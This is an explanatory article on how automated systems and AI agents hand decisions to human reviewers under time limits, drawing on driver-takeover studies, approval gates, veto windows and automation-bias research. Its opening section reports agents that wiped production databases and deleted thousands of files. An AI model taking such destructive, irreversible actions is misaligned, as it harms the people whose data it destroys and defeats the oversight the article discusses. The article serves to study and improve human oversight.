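# Escalating AI decisions to humans under tight time limits

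## What does it mean to escalate a decision to a human against a clock?

To escalate is to pass a decision, or direct control, from an automated system to a person. A partly automated car escalates when its software reaches its limits and the driver has to take the wheel. A hospital monitor escalates when it sounds an alarm for a nurse. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, escalate when they stop and ask someone for permission to run a command. The designers of all these systems count on the person to catch what the machine would get wrong. Whether the person can do so depends a good deal on time, because they may have only seconds or minutes to answer and may be busy with something else.

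One example can introduce most of the terms. An agent is cleaning up a company's data and plans next to delete a table of old customer records from the production database, the live database that the company's services run on. The table may no longer be needed, or it may be the only copy of something that the billing software reads once a month. At 3:00 the agent messages the database's owner, who is in a meeting until 3:25.

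The owner is the *reviewer*, the person to whom the system escalates. The *time budget* is the time from the request until an answer no longer helps; if the agent will go ahead at 3:10 regardless, the budget is ten minutes. *Response time* runs from the request to the reviewer's first deliberate action on it, so an owner who first deals with the message after the meeting has a response time of at least 25 minutes. The *default action* is what the system does if the budget ends without an answer, which here could be deleting the table or leaving it alone. An agent that leaves the table alone is in a *safe state*, a condition that a system can reach and hold at acceptable risk without a person, like a car stopped off the road. Even then, there may be a *wait cost*, the loss that builds up while the decision is unmade, such as storage fees and a late project.

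Agents have already destroyed live data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In July of that year, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described an agent running on the model Claude Opus 5 that mistook the production environment for the test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar allegation against the coding agent Claude Code. If the figures are right, the agent deleted more than 460 files a second. A person can't read a message, think about it and press stop that quickly, so for actions like these, all the time for a human decision has to come before the first command runs.

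### From request to effect

An escalation has seven steps. The system detects a decision it should not make alone and sends a request. The reviewer notices the request, understands it, decides, and acts on the decision. Then the action takes effect, which can be delayed if the agent's software checks for replies only periodically.

Suppose the owner looks at the phone during a lull, at 3:06. Reading the message takes half a minute, and finding out whether anything still uses the table takes another four, assuming the owner can do it from a phone at all. By then it is 3:10:30 and the answer is late. The owner worked quickly after seeing the message, but six of the ten minutes had already passed.

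The NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, divides the human part in much the same way. IDHEAS-ECA, its method for analysing what plant operators do, models an action as detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, and adds coordination between teams. The database owner needs to coordinate only if the question turns out to be one for another team, such as the billing department.

Engineers who study reactor accidents put these durations on a timeline. As Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets it out, the system time window runs from the reactor's shutdown to some undesired end state. Against it stand the time until operators receive a cue, the time they need to diagnose the problem and the time they need to carry out the response. Whatever is left over is the margin. The same sum for an escalation with time budget $B$ is

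$$\text{margin} = B - (t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}})$$

Detection time is not included in the brackets because the budget $B$ starts at the request. Slow detection reduces $B$ instead. If a car travelling at 30 metres a second recognises a closed lane 150 metres sooner, its driver has five more seconds to respond.

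A positive margin is only half of what success requires. The reviewer's decision must also be better than the default action, since the default is what would have happened anyway. Write $p$ for the probability that the answer takes effect within the budget, $V_r$ for the expected value of the reviewer's decision, $V_d$ for that of the default action and $C$ for the cost of asking, including the interruption and any wait cost. The gain from escalating is then

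$$G = p\,(V_r - V_d) - C$$

If $V_r$ is no higher than $V_d$, speed cannot rescue the arrangement.

It makes little sense to ask how useful a reviewer is before settling what the system does without one, as some invented figures show. Suppose one in five of the tables an agent wants to delete is still in use, deleting a table in use costs $100,000, and keeping an unused one costs $50. The reviewer approves every deletion of an unused table and stops 99 out of 100 deletions of tables in use. The misses cost $200 per request on average (0.2 × 0.01 × $100,000). Deleting every table by default would cost $20,000 per request, so the reviewer is a large improvement on that. Keeping every table by default would cost only $40 per request, so the reviewer is worse than that default, and would have to miss fewer than one in 500 of the tables in use to improve on it.

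An escalation can fail because the answer is late or because it is poor. The NRC treats these separately, so its overall probability of human error has one contribution from failures of cognition, *Pc*, and another from insufficient time, *Pt*. If the two were independent, a reviewer with a *Pt* of 0.2 and a *Pc* of 0.1 would succeed 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). They are probably not independent, because a reviewer can answer sooner by checking less. The owner in the meeting, for example, could have answered on time by tapping "approve" at 3:06:10 and skipping the four minutes of checking that were the reason for asking.

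Other things besides the clock push a reviewer that way, including *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and *approval fatigue*, in which people's responses get worse after an agent has repeatedly asked for their approval. Poor answers are also harder to spot afterwards than late ones. A late answer leaves a gap in the log, but a careless approval leaves the same entry as a careful one, so nobody can tell which it was until the billing run fails at the end of the month.

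### What silence does

The owner's silence between 3:00 and 3:25 has no fixed meaning. It depends on what the designers arranged beforehand.

In an *approval gate*, the action happens only if a person says yes. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, calls for a gate before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. The request must include the reason for it, the context, and the input needed from the person. In a *veto window*, the action happens after a set time unless a person says no. The message to the owner would then say that the deletion will happen at 3:10 unless the owner objects.

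Approval gates and veto windows are both old ideas. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. They range from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Most people know the levels from a later, condensed list, reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). In that list, level 5 is an approval gate, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and level 6 is a veto window, which allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

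A gate and a veto window are next to each other on the scale, and they hardly differ for a reviewer who answers promptly, but they have opposite results for the owner in the meeting. With a gate, the table is still there at 3:25 and the company has lost 25 minutes of an agent's work, whereas with a veto window the table is gone. A late answer to a gate does whatever harm the delay causes, while a late answer in a veto window allows whatever harm the reviewer would have prevented. Johnson and colleagues object to the scale in general on related grounds, arguing that its numbering makes autonomy appear to rise steadily when the levels mix together quite different functions.

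In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", so the definition required enough time. The condensed list has only "restricted time", which a five-second window satisfies even if the reviewer is asleep. Johnson and colleagues add that level 6 seems to assume a human who monitors the computer continuously, and that it should include a stop function, which the original table doesn't list. A designer who wants a veto window therefore has to provide both the monitoring and the stop function.

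Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels of automation for "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched them to cover all the activity of complex systems. As originally intended, a level applies to an action, not to an agent. Within one job, the agent in the example might read tables without telling anyone, rename them unless someone vetoes it, and delete them only with approval.

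In a *takeover*, the system stops doing the task and the person must resume direct control. A takeover has no level of its own, because the arrangement drops from high on the scale to level 1 in the middle of the activity. *Takeover time* is the response time in this situation, and most measurements of it come from drivers. A takeover is harder for the reviewer than a gate or a veto window because a yes or no isn't enough. To steer a car round an obstacle, for example, the person has to work out what is going on and then take a series of correct actions. Failing to respond is also more dangerous, because nobody is in control unless the system can reach a safe state alone. The closest equivalent in the database case would be an agent that gives up halfway through converting the records and leaves the owner to finish by hand.

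Some requests do not fit any of these because the agent lacks a fact rather than permission. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for running personal AI agents, separates permission requests from user questions for this reason. Designers can treat silence as a yes or a no, but an agent that needs to know which of two tables holds the current addresses cannot learn that from silence.

### Where the time limit comes from

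Some time limits come from physical processes that no interface designer can change, such as a car approaching an obstacle or a reactor heating up. Others come from what other people do. A price may move before a trader approves the order, or an attacker may copy files while the security team reads the alert. Many limits, however, exist only because someone does not want an agent to sit idle.

Asking what would get worse if the answer came an hour later helps tell these apart. For the old customer table, almost nothing would, unless the disk is about to fill up. Delay can matter much more for another action on the same list of permissions, permanently blocking a bank account. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, includes this among the actions that may need human approval. When an approval request times out, the system either terminates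 the action or holds it. Holding is harmless for the table, but if a thief is emptying the account, holding the block gives the thief more time to take money.

When the only time pressure comes from the agent sitting idle, engineers can remove most of it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that on long tasks the agent pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume on approval. *SemaClaw* saves the pending command with its arguments and rationale, so the session can resume after a delay of any length. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent keeps doing whatever work does not depend on the answer while it waits.

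*Right to History* (2026) treats a timeout as a rejection, but only if someone has configured a timeout. After a reviewer approves an action, the system runs its checks on the action again, because circumstances such as the agent's permissions may have changed during a long wait.

The best evidence on how much delay people who run agents accept comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, December 2025), which is based on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that have agents in real use. Among the 53 respondents with deployed agents who answered the question about maximum delay, 66% could accept minutes or longer and 34% needed a result in under a minute. The 66% includes the 17% who had not set a limit, who may not all be willing to wait. Among respondents who had set a limit, about 59% could accept minutes or longer.

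Interviewees explained why. An agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times faster than handing the task to a colleague, so a few extra minutes matter little, and some teams run requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five of the 20 cases needed responses in real time. Of the other 15, seven involved human review with relaxed timing, five ran in the background and three mixed the two patterns. Voice agents were the clear exception, because a caller expects replies at the pace of conversation and the developers cannot waive that limit.

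These figures support relaxing the time limit for many agents, but only indirectly. The survey asked about the delay until the final result, which would have to cover the agent's own work as well as any wait for a reviewer. Waits can also add up, since 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before needing a person. At ten steps between stops, a forty-step job could stop three times before finishing, and three 25-minute waits add up to 75 minutes. Pan and colleagues found that only 1.9% of respondents, one in 53, set the limit at hours to days.

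## How quickly can a person take over from an automated system?

Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while software drives. When a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane ahead, the car beeps and shows a message. Many researchers stop timing when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel.

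A driver's readiness to take over depends partly on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of driving automation at Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants. Most studies tested several conditions, so together they supplied 520 mean takeover times. The average of these means was 2.72 seconds, but the tasks differed so much that this figure doesn't describe any of them very well. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Near the fast end, participants who had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had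 a 60-second countdown.

### What makes people faster or slower

Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, because the car, the road and the scoring stay the same while one thing changes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences that such comparisons produced:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s | six or more |
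| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | six or more |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s | five or fewer |
| Other traffic, against none | +0.49 s | five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | six or more |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | five or fewer |
| Some request, against none | −0.58 s | six or more |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
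| Sound, against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | five or fewer |
| Vibration, against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | five or fewer |

Holding a phone delays takeover far more than looking at a fixed screen does. In a separate experiment, Zhang's group found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Mentally demanding tasks, such as remembering a sequence of positions, had no significant effect on takeover time, though a driver can touch the wheel quickly while still thinking about something else.

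Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 mean takeover times. For an urgent takeover at Level 3 with an audible request, a visual task and free hands, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device, the prediction rises to 2.71 seconds. The effects in the model multiply, so holding the device adds about 0.6 seconds to an urgent takeover and about 0.9 seconds to a relaxed one.

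The advantage of sound is less certain than the table suggests. In the model, removing the sound from the same urgent takeover lengthens it by only half a second, to 2.66 seconds. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues found an even smaller difference. Drivers talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds after a visual request and 2.32 seconds after an audible one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reprints these figures.

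A better reason to avoid purely visual takeover requests is that people miss them. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) alerted 40 drivers in a simulator with a sound and, at the same moment, an icon on the central console. Half of the drivers reported that they never saw the icon. Without the sound, some of them might never have taken over.

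Practice shortens takeover time by about a second, which makes the pooled average misleadingly short. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver on a real road may not have had a takeover request in months. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new kinds of alert.

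### Why people take longer when they have longer

Across studies, drivers also take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, even though their nerves and muscles do not slow down when the obstacle is further away. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds went with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds.

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for braking, between the ability to respond fast and the motivation to do so. A driver with two seconds to spare grabs the wheel, while one with ten seconds reasonably checks the mirrors and shifts in the seat first. Most measured takeover times therefore reflect both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to.

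The results on age fit this account. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age in six studies that compared age groups as far apart as 20 and 70. If takeover time measured only ability, the older groups should have taken longer. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry, or by becoming less absorbed in the other task.

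People don't always take longer when they have more time, though. When Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 2.98 and 3.47 seconds, then fell to 3.08. Clark and Feng's drivers were slightly quicker with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5. Both results are in the review by Liang and colleagues, and they suggest that extra time slows people most when the budget is very short, but the results vary a good deal between experiments.

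Measured response times are an unreliable basis for setting a time budget, because they depend partly on the budget people had when they were measured. Suppose drivers with a 7-second budget take 3 seconds on average. An engineer cannot conclude that a 4-second budget would leave them one second to spare. With less time, the drivers would probably start sooner, but perhaps by skipping the look in the mirror. Similarly, the 20 seconds that drivers took with the 60-second countdown does not show that anyone needs that long to take hold of a steering wheel. It is safest to measure people under the budget they will actually have.

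### The slowest drivers

The mean takeover time is the wrong figure to design for, even when it is measured under the right time budget. A car that allows only the average leaves too little time for a large share of its drivers, and those drivers are the most likely to crash.

Zhang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures how much the 520 group means vary, and each mean has already averaged out the differences between drivers in its group. Two standard deviations above the average, 5.6 seconds, is therefore not a budget that would cover nearly everyone. Drivers' times also vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Across the 397 conditions that reported both a mean and a standard deviation, the correlation between the two was 0.82.

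Takeover times are skewed to the right because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit on how long a response can take. In one experiment by Eriksson and Stanton that involved no emergency, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

*An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (Politis, Langdon and colleagues, 2018) tested drivers of widely varying ages in a simulator, comparing a plain countdown with interfaces that asked the driver questions about the road. Drivers accepted the countdown most readily. Given a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

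Assume that the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for response times, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. From the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the two parameters are

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

For $m = 19.8$ and $s = 9.3$, this gives $\sigma \approx 0.45$ and $\mu \approx 2.89$. The time within which a given share of drivers has taken over is $e^{\mu + z\sigma}$, where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. So the formula puts the time at about 37 seconds for 95% of drivers and about 51 seconds for 99%.

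A budget equal to the mean would be too short for 41% of these drivers. A budget long enough for 99 out of 100 would be more than two and a half times the mean, and about one driver in 300 would still not have taken over when the countdown ended. An ordinary bell curve would put the 99th percentile at only 41 seconds, but it would also imply that one driver in 60 took over before the request. The log-normal curve is still an assumption, and these drivers knew they had a minute, so most of them would have hurried if they had been given less time.

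The slowest real takeovers are probably slower than estimates from any curve fitted to such data. Some simulator drivers don't react at all before the collision, so they have no takeover time and are left out of the published mean. The studies also average only about 35 participants, so a typical experiment has almost no data beyond the 97th percentile. Zhang and colleagues say that accidents may come from cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and they decline to derive a safe time budget from their averages.

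### Test drivers and ordinary drivers on real roads

Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where drivers are in no physical danger from a crash. Records from real roads show faster responses. California requires companies that test automated cars on public roads to report disengagements, which occur when the automated mode switches off and a person takes over driving. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that early reports also had to include how long the driver took to take control. The timings therefore come from the first years of testing.

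*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed the first batch. After system failures, Google's drivers took over in 0.83 seconds on average across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84 seconds across 487. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) extended the analysis to 2017. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the extended analysis covered 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. The overall average in the review was 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure.

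This speed is not representative of ordinary drivers, because it comes from test drivers whom the companies train formally. Dixit and colleagues describe them as constantly alert, with instructions to take control whenever they feel it necessary. Their job is to wait for the kind of takeover that the experiments measure. The official measurement also starts only once the driver has been alerted, so Dixit and colleagues take it to exclude the time needed to perceive the problem.

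Another experiment by Eriksson and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it tested drivers both in a simulator and in a Tesla on a closed track. Favaro and colleagues list the times as 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds in the car, measured until the driver had completed the action. Some of the gap between simulators and roads therefore seems real, perhaps because people hurry more when the danger is physical. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for finding which conditions slow people down than for measuring exactly how many seconds they take.

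The Californian data also show why it is a mistake to rely on means. Google's and Mercedes-Benz's means are almost identical, but their standard deviations are 0.53 and 0.90 seconds. Under the same log-normal assumption as before, 99% of takeovers would happen within 2.7 seconds for Google and 4.4 seconds for Mercedes-Benz.

It is unclear whether even trained drivers stay this fast. Dixit and colleagues found that response times rose as test miles accumulated, and suggested that the drivers had come to trust the cars more. Using data up to 2017, Favarò and colleagues found no significant relationship between miles and response times at either Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, or Mercedes-Benz. They had only 23 and 15 data points, respectively, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

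Ordinary drivers often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, and examined 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the examined takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence that drivers anticipated a problem, because the median lead was 0.08 seconds and braking commonly switches the system off. But a driver who is watching the road can notice trouble without an alert from the car.

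At Level 2 that may be the only protection. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both are shorter than the shortest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly take over too late.

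### The time after the first touch

Takeover time ends when the driver starts to act, and the car still has to get round the obstacle. Among Wang and Zhou's drivers who were closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, the conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds more to resolve. (How well people steer and brake in those seconds is a subject of its own.) Liang and colleagues call the time that a designer adds for this the *takeover buffer*:

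$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

One review subtracted the takeover times measured in earlier experiments from the time budgets those experimenters had recommended. The difference, or buffer, averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. On these figures, responding to the request takes less than a third of the time a driver needs.

That proportion is more trustworthy than the six-second figure, which depends on the budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven experiments that the review lists, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15, which left a buffer of almost 12 seconds. Without their experiment, the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds.

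Liang, Calvert and van Lint had already tested the buffer in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). They put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each at 100 km/h, always with a 7-second budget and a collision blocking the lane ahead. Every driver got past safely. Results were best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds and differed little between 5 and 6, but the drivers wanted a budget longer than 7 seconds. Those who had taken over within 3 seconds preferred a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers preferred about 5.30.

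Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds was simply the time left when a driver took over within 1 or 2 seconds. The experiment may therefore show only that drivers who respond quickly also drive well. It also provides little evidence about longer budgets, since no buffer could exceed 7 seconds. The levelling-off between 5 and 6 seconds is suggestive, but a proper test would give the same drivers different budgets.

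Liang and colleagues want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same period, as Mercedes-Benz does with its fixed 10 seconds. They argue that more time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The predictions would also have to be accurate for slow drivers, since a system that predicts the average well could still give these drivers too little time.

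### From the driver's seat to the approval request

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a takeover into steps, from perception to response, that are much the same as those of any other escalation. But the times measured for drivers don't apply to people who review an AI agent's requests. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, and the first touch of the brake slows the car. A reviewer has to read the request and perhaps look something up before doing anything useful, and opening the message has no effect on the database.

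In the terms used for cars, then, nearly all of the reviewer's work falls in the buffer. Favaro and colleagues list an experiment by Forster and colleagues in which drivers who were reading a magazine looked back at the road within about 1.4 seconds, but took between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. Similarly, an agent that treats "message seen" as a response is measuring when the reviewer looked, which may be well before they are ready to act.

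Other findings should also apply to office work, though not necessarily to the same degree, and the experiments did not test this. A request that appears only on a screen is easy to miss. Someone in the middle of another task has to stop it first, as the driver has to put down the phone. A person will probably take longer to respond to a first request than to a second. If motivation works the same way, a reviewer who has until five o'clock will often answer later than one who has ten minutes, even without needing the extra time.

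The largest difference between drivers and reviewers is that drivers are in the car. They may be distracted or even asleep, but an alarm a metre away will usually reach them. A reviewer can be in a meeting with their phone switched off, in which case a better alert would not help.

Some invented figures for the owner of the customer table show how absence affects the time to a decision. Suppose the owner spends a fifth of working hours in half-hour meetings without reading messages, and otherwise starts on a request at once. Reading and checking take four and a half minutes, as before, and requests arrive at random moments. With a budget of ten minutes, about 16% of decisions would come too late, nearly all of them because of meetings, even though the average time to a decision is seven and a half minutes. To get 95% of decisions in time, the agent would have to wait up to 27 minutes. Eliminating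 the half-minute of reading, with the budget still at ten minutes, would raise the share in time only from 83.7% to 84%.

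## How good are decisions made in seconds?

Reviewers who rush to meet a time limit may make worse decisions. Researchers have measured this decline in driving simulators and, more recently, in experiments on people making decisions with AI advice.

### Five seconds or seven

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The employees did a visual search task on a screen, having been told that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the car signalled them to take over. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash in their lane. The car sounded a tone at that moment, when half of the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and the other half were 7 seconds away.

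On average, the drivers with 5 seconds started to brake or steer at least a second sooner than the others, but they drove worse. They braked more often, although they only had to steer into the empty middle lane. Three of the 15 overreacted, making unnecessary full stops or swerving onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with less time also checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority checked the blind spot, so a car there could have caused a second crash.

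Gold and colleagues take braking as a sign that the driver had too little time. Braking is sensible for a driver who doesn't yet know whether the next lane is free, because it gives them time to find out, but sudden braking endangers the cars behind.

Peak acceleration, which shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip, averaged 6.81 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.67 m/s² with 7, but with only 28 drivers that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42). Both averages were much more clearly above those of 13 people who came upon the same crash while driving by hand, with no warning tone (2.89 m/s² with 5 seconds and 1.78 m/s² with 7). Drivers with the 7-second budget had slightly more time left after their first reaction than manual drivers with 5 seconds, yet braked and swerved about twice as hard, so they seem to have lacked knowledge of the road around them as well as time.

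Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers. In several of them, shorter time budgets led to harder braking and swerving, more weaving within the lane and more crashes. The review also fitted a line to the average takeover times, which rose by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. By that estimate, a driver given four more seconds would take about one second longer to respond and have about three more seconds for the manoeuvre.

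It is harder to say how much worse a rushed takeover is. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found that 71 papers measured quality in dozens of ways. Seventeen used the shortest time to collision that the driver allowed, and only seven counted collisions. The papers also differed on where takeover time ends, with steering thresholds for the driver's first manoeuvre ranging from 0.25 to 10 degrees. A "worse" takeover may therefore mean a wobble in one experiment and a crash in another, so nobody can tell from these results how many more crashes happen when drivers have one second less to take over.

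### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

Drivers can act before they are ready because, according to McDonald and colleagues, a takeover involves physical, visual and cognitive processes that run in parallel. The driver moves hands and feet to the controls, scans the road, and works out what to do. Moving the hands requires no knowledge of the situation, so the driver can be holding the wheel while still finding out why the car made a noise. The order can also reverse, as when a driver who is eating chooses a manoeuvre before finding somewhere to put the food.

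Acting early does little harm if the driver can correct the action. After the first input, drivers keep watching what the car does and adjusting. Someone who touches the brake while still looking around can release it a moment later. A swerve into an occupied lane can't be corrected this way, and neither can approving the deletion of a database table. Reviewers who press "approve" before they understand the request need some other way to undo their answer.

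### What a deadline does to a judgement

People can usually answer faster only by accepting more errors, a pattern psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Evidence-accumulation models, which McDonald and colleagues consider promising for simulating takeovers, offer a simple explanation. In these models, a person gradually collects evidence for each answer and responds when the balance reaches a threshold. A high threshold makes the person slow but accurate, and a short deadline forces the person to lower it.

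Someone who expects the machine to be right starts closer to "yes" than to "no". The lower the threshold for deciding, the less evidence they need to reach "yes" and the more their answer depends on what they believed before looking.

Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 95% of a machine's proposals are right, and the reviewer knows this. The reviewer examines each proposal until reaching a chosen level of confidence that it is right or that it is wrong, and then answers. If the evidence arrives in small steps, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves is

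$$\frac{KR - 1}{K^2 - 1}$$

Here $R$ is the odds, before the reviewer looks at a proposal, that it is correct, which are 19 to 1 in this case. $K$ is the odds at which the reviewer stops, such as 99 to 1 for 99% confidence. The times in the table assume that a reviewer needs a minute on average to reach 99.9% confidence.

| Confidence the reviewer wants | Average time examining | Wrong proposals approved |
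|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 60 s | 2% |
| 99% | 26 s | 19% |
| 97% | 9 s | 59% |
| 95% | 0 s | 100% |

A reviewer who spends nine seconds on a proposal judges 97% of all proposals correctly but misses more than half of the wrong ones. If the reviewer expects 95% of proposals to be right, that expectation already meets the threshold, so the reviewer has no reason to look.

Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and they may misjudge how reliable the machine is. The model also treats a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal as equally bad. If a mistaken approval is much worse, for example because it deletes a table that nobody can restore, the reviewer should demand more confidence before approving than before refusing.

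A well-designed system escalates the cases in which its confidence is low, so its proposals in those cases should be wrong more often than usual. A reviewer who has watched the system do well all week may trust its proposals too much in the escalated cases.

### Does time pressure increase automation bias?

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong suggestion from the system. Both differ from *reliance*, which is how much someone follows the system whether it is right or wrong, so a person can rely heavily on an accurate system and rarely make either error.

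Automation bias can be severe even in experiments that weren't designed to rush participants. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

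Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects decisions made with AI help in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so on its own it would score an average of 0.70.

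In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the AI's advice at the start of each puzzle, the timer cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds. They also repeated more of the AI's wrong or second-best answers, 59% compared with 41% without the timer. Their score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, while the score of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

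People under pressure followed more bad advice but still did much better than they would have done alone, so their reliance was not simply a failure. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% with a time limit, or 56.5% after an adjustment for difficulty. When people's own accuracy drops that far, following a reasonably good machine more often is sensible on average, but it does little to help if they were asked in order to catch the machine's mistakes.

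Swaroop and colleagues found no significant rise in overreliance in their first experiment, with 159 people. Participants alternated between 5-minute blocks with and without the timer, and once they had worked with it, they stayed fast after it was removed. If reviewers behave similarly, relaxing their deadlines will not immediately restore careful checking.

The evidence from professionals is also mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a 10-second countdown. The AI's estimate had more weight in the experts' answers with the countdown (a coefficient of 0.48) than without it (0.41).

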